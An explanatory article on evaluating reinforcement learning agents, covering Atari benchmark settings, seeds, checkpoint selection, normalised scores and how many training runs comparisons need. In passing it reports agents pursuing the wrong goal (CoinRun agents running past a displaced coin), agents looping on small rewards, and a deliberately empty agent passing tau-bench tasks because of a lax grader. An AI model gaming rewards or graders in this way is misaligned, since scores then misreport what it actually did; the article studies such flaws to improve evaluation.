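# How reinforcement learning agents are evaluated

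## Reinforcement learning agents and the questions asked about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Engineers use it when they can score an outcome but cannot write down the right move for every situation, as with video games, walking robots and, more recently, language models that use software tools. The trained program is called an *agent*, and the game, simulator or real setting in which it acts is called the *environment*. The obvious way to evaluate an agent is to add up the reward it collects, but this total doesn't fully show what the agent has learned, because agents with the same score can have learned quite different things.

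### The loop between agent and environment

A reinforcement learning agent receives observations from its environment, such as the pixels on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot. The agent's *policy*, a rule that is usually a neural network, maps each observation to an action, or to probabilities from which the agent draws an action. The action changes the environment, which returns the next observation and a reward, a single number that is often zero. This repeats until the task ends or time runs out, and each attempt is called an *episode*. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. To test the trained agent, evaluators usually stop adjusting the policy and run it as it is.

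An agent's observation rarely shows everything that matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door but could be in any of several places, each calling for a different move. Many policies therefore also take some history as input. Agents that play Atari console games, a long-standing test in the field, typically receive four recent frames stacked together. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that changing how many frames the agent receives, or how many the game skips between actions, can shift the score a lot.

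The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For an episode of n steps with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one 17 steps ahead counts as 0.84, so training favours the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same however far ahead it is. Murphy illustrates the drawback with a short row of squares that has a reward at one end. From the middle square, a step away from the goal is worth as much as a step towards it, because the agent can always turn round and get there later.

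Returns vary from episode to episode, since the starting position, the environment's responses and the policy's own choices may all involve chance. The *value* of a policy π is its expected return, the average over all that chance:

V(π) = E[G], when the agent follows π

Researchers usually estimate a value by running the policy for many episodes and averaging the returns. On Atari, they train with a discount factor γ below 1 but report the undiscounted total, so the published number measures something slightly different from the quantity the algorithm was optimising. Castro accepts that this may be a reasonable way to set a test, but asks researchers to state the discount factors used in both training and evaluation.

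### Algorithm, agent and environment

An evaluation may concern the learning algorithm, one agent that the algorithm produced, or how well the environment works as a test. The algorithm and the agent are easy to confuse. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) say that an agent is like one laboratory rat in a maze, while an algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies. Agents from the same algorithm differ because their networks start from different random weights and they learn from different experience, so one agent is not enough to describe the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, the algorithm that brought deep neural networks to Atari play, on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. Most agents finished with a return near −450, while some reached about −250,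 so the mean of roughly −425 describes neither group well.

A claim about an algorithm therefore needs many training runs, and extra test episodes cannot stand in for them. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, worked out why. Suppose researchers train R agents and test each one for N episodes. The variance of the overall average is then

A/R + S/(R × N)

where A is the variance between the agents' own average returns and S is the variance between episodes of a single agent. More episodes shrink only the term that contains S. The team estimated both quantities on five simulated-robot tasks, using ten runs and ten episodes per run. On the task with the noisiest episodes, reaching for a target with an arm, going from 10 to 100 episodes per agent would cut the standard deviation by a factor of only about 1.2. On a walking task, where A was about 80,000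 and S about 1,900, it would make almost no difference. Ten times as many training runs would cut it by a factor of 3.2 on either task.

A company about to deploy one trained robot controller mainly needs to know how that controller behaves over many episodes and in varied conditions, rather than how other agents produced by the same algorithm might behave. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between evaluating a fixed policy and evaluating the algorithm that trains it. For a fixed policy, it measures how widely returns spread across repeated episodes and the average return in the worst fraction of episodes, a measure from finance called "conditional value at risk". In the paper's tests, the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable. The controller also needs to be tested in varied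 conditions, because repeating episodes in an unchanged setting only makes the estimate for that setting more precise.

The choice of environment can also determine the result. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran the same algorithms on two standard versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. In the version from the Gym software library, the episode ends when the robot topples. In the version from the DeepMind Control Suite, the robot has an extra joint and the episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls. SAC, a popular algorithm, solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. Two algorithms that learn a predictive model of the environment did at least as well as SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version. Each result came from 30 training runs, so chance is an unlikely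 explanation. The team suspected that the early ending explained the difference, but when they removed it from the Gym version, only one of the three algorithms got much worse.

Less visible settings matter too. Two popular code libraries end an Atari episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others do not. Castro found this choice alone can have a large effect on performance. A score applies to an agent in a particular version of a particular environment, and may not hold in other versions or environments.

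### Three policies in a corridor

Even with the environment pinned down, a perfect score can have several explanations. Take a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. The agent starts on square 4, sees the whole corridor, and can step left, step right or stand still. A coin lies on square 10, at the right-hand end. Touching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode stops after 20 steps with a return of 0. Suppose that training has produced three agents:

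- The coin-seeker finds the coin in its observation and steps towards it.
- The right-mover always steps right.
- The replayer steps right six times, as it did in training, and then stands still.

All three agents reach the coin on the sixth step, so each has a return of 1, or 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.99. Running more episodes would give the same returns, because the corridor never varies. To distinguish the agents, an evaluator has to change the corridor. The table gives each agent's undiscounted return, with the agent's final square in brackets.

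| Corridor | Coin-seeker | Right-mover | Replayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 (square 10) | 1 (square 10) | 1 (square 10) |
| Coin moved to square 7 | 1 (square 7) | 1 (square 7) | 1 (square 7) |
| Coin moved to square 0 | 1 (square 0) | 0 (square 10) | 0 (square 10) |
| Corridor extended to square 14, coin at the new end | 1 (square 14) | 1 (square 14) | 0 (square 10) |
| Corridor extended to square 14, coin on square 0 | 1 (square 0) | 0 (square 14) | 0 (square 10) |

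Moving the coin to square 7 does not distinguish the agents, because the right-mover and the replayer bump into it on their way past. Moving it to square 0, behind the starting point, singles out the coin-seeker. Extending the corridor singles out the replayer, which stops four squares short. Neither change alone identifies the right-mover, which copes with the longer corridor but misses a coin on its left. Making both changes at once separates all three agents in a single episode, but only if the evaluator watches where they go, because the right-mover and the replayer both score 0 and finish on different squares.

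Passing every test would not prove that the coin-seeker is seeking coins, because an agent that walks to any object on the floor would produce the same results. Each change to the corridor rules out an alternative explanation that somebody has thought of, and further explanations would require further tests.

### What evaluators want to know

The most basic question is how well the agent performs. In the corridor, it earns a return of 1 out of a possible 1, but that result applies only to the original layout. Another question is whether training the agent again would give the same result. A second run might produce an agent that moves right where the first produced one that seeks the coin, and the training scores would not show the difference.

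Evaluators ask whether the agent uses what it sees. The replayer does not, and such an agent can pass some real tests. The original Atari system, for example, is deterministic, so a memorised sequence of actions can work there. In a corridor this bare, the right-mover does not need to look either, though it would if there were pits to jump. Another question is whether the agent can cope with new settings, which the longer corridor tests in a small way. Evaluators also ask what the agent is pursuing, because an agent may cope well and still pursue the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that agents trained on the video game CoinRun dodged the obstacles but ran past a displaced coin to the end of the level.

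Evaluators also ask where the agent fails. Five corridors are easy to check by hand, but a robot may meet more situations than anyone can test, and the dangerous ones may be rare. Another question is what the agent represents internally. A network could encode the coin's position but step right regardless, and someone would have to examine the network's activity to find out. Finally, evaluators need to know whether the agent did the task at all. If a bug in the corridor's code gave the reward when the agent pushed against the end wall, a return of 1 would not be evidence that the agent had fetched the coin.

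### Language models as agents

The same questions apply to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, when they act as agents. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that assembles the model's prompts, calls tools for it and tracks the task's progress. This code is also commonly called a *scaffold*. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses WebShop, a simulated online shop, as its example. The observation is the current web page and the shopping instruction. The model reads the history so far and writes a short text action, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The environment then returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more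 reward over whole episodes, whereas earlier uses of the method on language models mostly rewarded single answers.

Scores for these agents can be doubted for the same reasons as the corridor's. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because some of the tasks are impossible by design and the grader accepted an empty response as a correct refusal. Scores can also be too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven of the recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, some of which sent the agent to search engines that no longer worked. An agent's reward can also rise while its procedure gets worse, so *Safe Reinforcement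 Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) pairs the mean reward with a check for "blind commitment", in which an agent makes a decision about a patient without first asking for any of the information the decision depends on.

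## How a benchmark score is produced

Researchers usually publish a benchmark result as one number per game or one number for a whole set of games. That number depends on many choices, some of which can affect it as much as a better algorithm would. Atari games are a good example because researchers have used them for over a decade and have argued about nearly every setting.

Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. It runs about 60 games on an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the console has 128 bytes of memory, colour video of 210 × 160 pixels at 60 frames a second, and 18 possible actions from a joystick and a fire button. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues write in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that these games are attractive for research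 because they are varied, people find them challenging, and independent companies made them, so no researcher could shape them to suit an algorithm.

### From the screen to the agent

In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Standard software shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels before the agent sees it. The agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. This *frame skipping* speeds up the game and simplifies learning, and it gives the agent 15 decisions per second of game time.

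The software also merges the last two frames of each group of four, because Atari games often drew an object only on every other frame. It then stacks the four latest merged images so that the network's input shows which way a ball is moving. The ALE's creators repeated each action for five frames, and DQN's developers changed this to four. Changes like this can shift scores a lot.

Researchers also choose which actions the agent can take. Most code libraries offer only the actions that have distinct effects in the game being played, which in the shooting game Phoenix means 8 of the 18. This gives the agent some knowledge of the game that it would otherwise have to learn. When Castro trained DQN with the reduced and the full sets, the choice had a large effect on performance. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) add in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the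 reduced set for some games changed between versions of the Atari library, which caused trouble for people trying to reproduce a Breakout result. They follow Machado and colleagues in using all 18 actions in every game. Even with all 18, the agent's controls differ from those of the original Breakout, which people played with a continuously turning knob.

### Playing and scoring an episode

Point values vary enormously between games, so DQN's developers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. This let them use the same learning settings for every game, but it also means that the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. The published score counts both in full, so an agent that collects small rewards and ignores a rare large one may score poorly despite doing what its training encouraged. Training also discounts later rewards, which adds to the mismatch,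 although Machado and colleagues note that agents trained with discounting tend to get higher undiscounted scores because it discourages them from putting off scoring.

Breakout gives the player several lives. If a training episode ends whenever the agent loses one, the agent can't earn any more reward in that episode, so it may learn to avoid losing lives. DQN's developers trained it this way but let test episodes run to the end of the game. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the "game over" signal, partly because the life counter is game-specific information and earlier work found that ending episodes early can also hurt performance. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end training episodes when a life is lost by default, but Gymnasium and Dopamine don't. If someone compares a baseline from one library with a new algorithm built in another, the difference in scores could come from this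 setting.

Evaluators also limit how long an episode can last. Machado and colleagues stopped play after 5 minutes, whereas many other papers allow 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so the longer limit gives about six times the score. Several strong agents may then reach nearly the same maximum score, and the small differences between them mean little. Toromanoff and colleagues argue for no limit. When they removed it, they ran into a bug in Battle Zone, where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. They solved this by stopping an episode after 5 minutes without any reward.

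A score also depends on whether the agent explores during the test. During training, DQN takes a random action with a small probability ε, to keep trying alternatives, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. An evaluator can switch off the random actions for the test, but Machado and colleagues report that Atari agents tend to do better with some randomness left in, and many published test scores include it. Evaluators often also add randomness to the game, through random starts or "sticky" actions that sometimes repeat, to stop agents from relying on a memorised sequence.

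Toromanoff and colleagues measured the combined effect of such choices on Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN. They used a scale where random play scores 0% and the human world record scores 100%. Rainbow's median score across games was 4.20% in the originally published results. When the team retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives, the median fell to 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under identical procedures. The comparison is rough because the team had the resources for only one training run on most games, and the original scores came from the best policy in each run while the new ones averaged episodes near the end of training.

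The choice of games can reverse the ranking of algorithms. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five training runs per game, and found that DQN scored higher on some subsets and Rainbow on others. The ALE's creators had proposed tuning algorithms on a few games and testing them on the rest, but many researchers now tune and test on the same games. Castro recommends using separate games for tuning and testing, and looking at the results for each game.

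Scores also depend on training length. The traditional budget is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. A popular alternative, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play. An algorithm that learns quickly at first may outscore another on Atari 100k but fall behind it by 200 million frames.

### Which policy the score describes

Training produces a long series of policies, and the published score could come from any of them. Some researchers test the final policy. Others save checkpoints, test each one and report the best. A third option is to skip separate tests and average the scores of episodes played during training.

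Reporting the best checkpoint can hide instability. In an example Machado and colleagues give from the game Centipede, an older type of algorithm reached a high score early and then collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but it maintained its performance better. Both the best checkpoint and the average over all of training favour the older algorithm. They therefore proposed averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes before fixed points, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

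Reporting the best checkpoint's score also biases the result upward. Suppose an agent has stopped improving and every checkpoint is worth exactly 1,000 points, but a short test gives either 900 or 1,100 with equal chance. With two checkpoints, the higher result is 1,100 three times out of four and 900 otherwise, so it averages 1,050. If the test errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, the best of ten checkpoints averages about 1,154 and the best of a hundred about 1,251. A researcher who tests more checkpoints will, on average, report a higher score for the same agent. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes removes this bias, and in this example would bring the average back to 1,000.

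Picking a good checkpoint is still sensible if the policies really do differ. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how well the usual ways of picking one work. They trained PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, on seven simulated control tasks such as walking and landing a spacecraft, with 30 runs per task. To find out how good each policy really was, they ran it for 500 episodes. They then compared three rules:

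- **Last:** keep the final policy.
- **Train:** keep the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes.
- **Validation:** pause at intervals to test the current policy on 5 separate episodes, and keep the one with the best average. These tests added about 20% to the cost of training.

The team defined three measures, each running from 0 to 1. *Degradation* is how far the last policy has fallen below the best one so far:

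degradation = (best − last) / (best − the lower of last and the average so far)

*Accuracy* is how much of the available improvement the selected policy keeps:

accuracy = (selected − worst) / (best − worst)

*Efficiency* is the share of training that had passed when a policy at least as good as the selected one first appeared. Suppose that after 100 updates the best policy is worth 1,000, the worst 100, the average 500 and the last 700. Degradation is 300/500 = 0.6, and keeping the last policy gives an accuracy of 600/900 = 0.67. If the first policy worth at least 700 appeared at update 40, efficiency is 0.4, and the other 60 updates did not improve the reported result. For the validation rule, the team compared the selected policy with the best one that training could have reached with the validation time added, which made the accuracy test harder.

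Typical degradation ranged from 0.02 on the spacecraft task to 0.44 on one of the walking tasks. Echevarrieta and colleagues split each task into early, middle and late phases, giving 21 cases. The last policy had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of them, so keeping it was rarely disastrous. Its efficiency reached 0.75 in only 6 cases, compared with 19 for the policy chosen by validation. The table shows how often one rule picked a better policy than another, excluding ties.

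| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats train | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Train beats last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Training scores were a poor guide, probably because PPO had used the same episodes to update the policy. The accuracy figures look better than they otherwise might because zero is set at the score of the run's worst policy, which may be close to random. All the results come from one algorithm. Still, they are a good reason to use separate validation episodes when choosing a single agent to deploy. An average over late training is more informative for judging whether an algorithm learns steadily, because it includes the collapses that checkpoint selection removes.

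Researchers have no single convention for how much of training to average when computing a score. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) averages scores over the final 10% of training, and *ANO* (2026) over the final 2%. This choice can affect a comparison between algorithms. When the first paper averaged over all of training instead, its agent, Wayfarer, improved relative to DreamerV3 and matched or beat it on every summary statistic.

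### Scores relative to a human player

A score of 80 is superb in Boxing and dismal in Alien, so researchers rescale each game before averaging. The human-normalised score is

(agent − random) / (human − random)

where each term is an average score in the same game. The table works this out for DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The agent's scores are Atari 100k results listed in *NASDAQ* (2026), and the reference scores come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

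| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 6.8 |

In Breakout, for example, the agent beats random play by 8.3 points and the human beats random play by 28.8, so the agent's normalized score is 8.3/28.8 = 0.29. The mean over the three games is 2.4, far above the human level of 1, although the agent scores well below the human in two of them. The mean can mislead in the same way on the full benchmark, where DreamerV3's mean is 1.25. This is one reason many papers also report the median or the interquartile mean.

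The "human" in most of these tables is a professional games tester employed by DQN's developers for their 2015 paper. However, *ANO* takes its human scores for three games from a different source, which gives round figures of 3,000 or 4,000 points. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) allows either an average or a best human score as the reference. Readers need to know which human reference a paper used to interpret a normalised score of 1.

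Toromanoff and colleagues objected that the tester played far worse than the best humans, so beating the tester did not justify the word "superhuman". They collected world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median record was about 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow. They rescaled the scores so that each game's world record was 100%. With no limit on episode length, Rainbow had a median score of 2.83% and beat the record in only 3 games.

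World records are a harsh standard for an agent's average score because a record is the best of many attempts, sometimes after hours of play. It has the same upward bias as the score of the best of many checkpoints. Records show that much higher scores are possible, but not how well a strong player would usually do.

Both references also rely on the game's own points. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore what a person would consider the aim of the game. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) therefore reports the human-normalised score alongside a second score based on the main goals described in the game's manual.

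### Environments with a known optimum

On most benchmarks, nobody knows the highest score that a policy could achieve, and neither the tester's score nor the record holder's marks it. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by reversing the usual order of design. Normally, a researcher decides how the environment responds to actions and then looks for the best policy. They first choose the cost of each step and the lowest achievable total cost from every state, and then work out an environment that matches those choices.

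A simplified example shows how. A cart is at distance s from a target, and the agent chooses a push, a. Each step costs 1.5s² + a², the discount factor is 0.5, and the designer wants the lowest possible total cost to be 2s². The cart's next position will be f(s) + a, where the designer still has to find f. The best total cost must equal the cost of the current step plus the discounted best cost from the next position, when the agent picks the best push:

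2s² = minimum over a of [1.5s² + a² + 0.5 × 2(f(s) + a)²]

The best push is a = −f(s)/2. Substituting it gives 2s² = 1.5s² + f(s)²/2, which holds if f(s) = s. So the cart should stay where it is when nobody pushes it, and the best policy is to halve the distance to the target at every step. From s = 2, the total cost of this policy is 8. The total is 6 + 4 = 10 for jumping straight to the target, and 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 for never moving.

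The *optimality gap* is the agent's value minus the optimal value, divided by the size of the optimal value. If costs are counted as negative rewards, jumping has a gap of (−10 + 8)/8 = −0.25 and never moving has a gap of −0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same idea to simulated robot arms with several joints and to vehicles with inertia, and add random noise. In these environments, the noise raises the optimal cost by a constant but doesn't change the best policy.

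The team tested five standard algorithms. On the vehicles, PPO came first with an average gap of −15.8, and the other four had gaps between −5,600 and −14,600. PPO's gap means that its costs were nearly 17 times the optimum, which a ranking would not have shown. PPO had also trained for longer on the vehicles than some of the other algorithms. On the arms, the best algorithm depended on whether the starting positions varied. When they did, TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, did best with a gap of −58.5, though PPO's result was too uncertain to rule out a tie. When every episode started from the same position, PPO did best with −64.6 and TD3 fell to about −1,530.

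The method works only for a narrow class of environments. Actions must affect the next state linearly, and the noise must follow a bell curve. In the versions the team tested, costs are also quadratic. A small gap in these environments does not guarantee good performance on a task that breaks these assumptions. Researchers also designed these environments to test learning algorithms, so they lack the independence that made Atari games attractive.

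### Atari's standing in late 2026

Some agents now beat the human tester's scores on average after only the two hours of play that Atari 100k allows. Castro wrote in 2025 that further gains had become hard to find and that many researchers regarded the ALE as saturated. He concedes that it may have outlived its usefulness if the aim were only to play Atari well, but defends it as a familiar and varied set of games for studying how and why algorithms work.

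A year later, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) wrote in *JAXtari* that it was still the most-used reinforcement learning benchmark. They consider it "far from being solved", because agents with superhuman average scores often fail when someone changes or even simplifies a game. To make such experiments easier, they rewrote more than 45 of the games to run on graphics processors. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week to train an agent on one game for 200 million frames. With the rewritten games, PPO can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on a single processor.

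The new versions are not exact copies. Delfosse and colleagues compared PPO's learning curves on 15 games, with three runs each, and found similar curves and final scores of the same order of magnitude. This is close enough for studying how agents learn, but small differences in timing and collisions may remain, so JAXtari scores are not directly comparable with scores from the original emulator.

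## How many training runs a comparison needs

Suppose two research groups score their algorithms the same way, using the same games, episode limits and checkpoint rule, and one algorithm gets 0.50 while the other gets 0.55. The algorithm with the higher score may be better, but each score comes from only the few agents that a group trained, and training another few could have reversed the order. Researchers need to know how much scores vary between runs, and how many runs it takes to detect a real difference despite that variation.

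### Why two runs of one algorithm differ

Agents start from different random weights and explore partly at random, and many environments are partly random too. Early differences can grow because an agent generates its own training data. An agent that happens to find a reward in its first few episodes may spend the rest of training in different parts of the environment from one that doesn't.

Programs derive these random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and papers often write "five seeds" to mean five runs. Runs with the same seed can still produce different results, because graphics processors and machine-learning libraries introduce other variations. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an Atari algorithm 100 times, repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, and found little correlation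 between the two sets of scores. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, could reproduce an agent's weights exactly by repeating its seed on a laptop processor. Exact repetition helps when checking someone's work, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with other seeds.

Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that results in deep reinforcement learning can change with the random seed and with details of the code. In the same year, Colas and colleagues studied how many runs a comparison needs.

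Each run supplies only one of the agents that an algorithm might produce, so extra test levels, like extra episodes, cannot replace extra runs, as Reveron-Fonseca's experiment shows. It used a small grid world in which an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Two types of agent trained 30 times each, and every trained agent then played the same 64 unseen maps several times. For one type of agent, the variance of the average score on those maps is

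A/R + B/(R × M) + S/(R × M × K)

where R is the number of runs, M the number of maps and K the number of times each agent plays each map. A is the variance between runs, B reflects the fact that different agents find different maps hard, and S is the chance variation when one agent replays one map. More maps shrink B's and S's contributions, but only more runs shrink A's.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how the agents are scored. About ten pairs of runs could detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Some studies instead record only whether each agent "acquired" the task, defined here as a success rate of at least 75% on two consecutive checks. Chance in the test episodes caused 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no score, and detecting the same difference with it would take about a hundred pairs.

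### From the size of a gain to a number of runs

A standard formula gives the number of runs that each of two algorithms needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference that the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this calculation for reinforcement learning on language models, where its runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per algorithm, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Many published gains are around 2 points, but almost no researchers train each algorithm a hundred times.

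Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving both algorithms the same environment seed and analysing the difference between their scores, so that a difficult starting position affects both and largely cancels out. This requires separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. With a shared generator, a larger network draws more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the two agents start in different places despite having the same seed.

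The formula also assumes that averages vary roughly as they would for bell-shaped data, which may not hold when a few runs fail badly. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, gives an example from Mountain Car. Each run either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. One evolved algorithm failed in two of three runs, for an average of −178.6, and in two of ten runs, for an average of −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20%, three runs will include at least two failures about one time in ten.

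A small number of runs can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's runs went very badly on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. Ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no such failure, and in that case the researcher overestimates average performance and underestimates the spread. Patterson and colleagues needed around 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

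A confidence interval shows how precisely a researcher has estimated an algorithm's average performance, and it narrows towards zero as the number of runs grows. Someone who plans to train and deploy a single agent may care more about how much performance varies between agents, which more runs do not reduce. Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval* for this purpose, which is a range that contains, with say 95% confidence, the performance of 90% of the agents the algorithm would produce. Papers often show either interval as a shaded band around a learning curve, so readers need to check which one it is.

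### A hundred runs of five algorithms

Most earlier papers on the Atari 100k benchmark used three or five runs. To measure how badly such small studies can mislead, Agarwal and colleagues trained five influential algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games, giving 2,600 scores per algorithm. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing a few runs at random from this pool, computing the median score across games that a paper would report, and repeating the draw 100,000 times.

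The medians varied so much that a published ranking could easily have come out differently. DER, for example, had a lower published median than OTR but may well be the better algorithm. The team estimated that a reliable median needs closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. For example, suppose an algorithm always scores 0.4 on one game, always scores 1 on a second, and scores either 0 or 1 with equal chance on a third. Its true averages are 0.4, 1 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. A study with one run per game gets a median of 0.4 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.7. With two runs per game, the average falls to 0.6. In the Atari data, SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its average advantage of 0.08 over a version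 of DrQ. The size and direction of the bias differed between algorithms, so it does not cancel out when they are compared.

To find how many runs are needed to detect a real improvement, the team compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Even with 100 runs, differences of 20% between SPR and an unaltered copy were still possible by chance.

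The way a score is selected can also bias a comparison, and more runs would not correct this. CURL's published result took the best of ten evaluations during training, which biases a score upward in the same way as reporting the best checkpoint. By this rule, CURL appeared to have a higher median than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, its result was far above CURL's published one. SUNRISE's published result took the best of eight settings for each game. The team imitated this with DER by "tuning" a dummy setting that had no effect, and this alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

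### Summaries and intervals for a few runs

Since few groups can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways of reporting three to ten runs that show the remaining uncertainty. The main one is the *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would change if someone repeated the study. With N runs on each game, it works as follows:

1. For each game, draw N scores at random from that game's runs, putting each score back before the next draw. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 might give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.
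2. Compute the chosen summary, such as the interquartile mean, from the drawn scores for all games.
3. Repeat this many times. The team used 50,000 repeats.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

"Stratified" means that the method resamples each game's runs separately. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores to draw from, so the method works better for a whole benchmark than for one game. To test it, the team trained DER another 100 times and checked how often intervals from small samples contained the value from all 200 runs. Ten runs per game gave good intervals, but three gave intervals that were too narrow. For the average score on a single game, even 20 runs could be too few.

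The interval covers only uncertainty about results on the same set of games. If a researcher also resamples the games to estimate how the algorithm would do on a different set, the interval becomes much wider. Two algorithms may still differ when the interval for their difference includes zero. With five runs, for example, the interval for SPR's median gain over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18.

Researchers also have to choose a summary statistic. Suppose eight runs across a benchmark have human-normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.0. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45. The *optimality gap*, where lower is better, is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1, scores above 1 count as zero shortfall, which gives (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7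 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/8 ≈ 0.51.

| Summary | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.49 | That one run supplies most of the total; without it the mean is 0.41 |
| Median | 0.35 | The size of nearly all the scores; it stays the same if the three lowest are all 0 |
| IQM | 0.45 | The best and worst quarters; it stays the same if the two lowest fall to −5 |
| Optimality gap | 0.51 | Everything above the target; it stays the same if 9.0 becomes 1.0 |

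Outlier scores affect the IQM less than the mean, and the IQM uses more of the data than the median, so detecting an improvement takes fewer runs. Its bias in the Atari data was also much smaller than the median's. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected IQM changed by only 0.006, while its expected median changed by 0.05.

Dropping the extremes is riskier within a single environment. Patterson and colleagues saw some DQN agents fly off the screen in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task, and others learn to jump off the edge every time in Cliff World. An IQM would remove such agents from the results, even though their failures are part of the algorithm's behavior. Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM most useful across many games, some of which are trivial and others nearly impossible.

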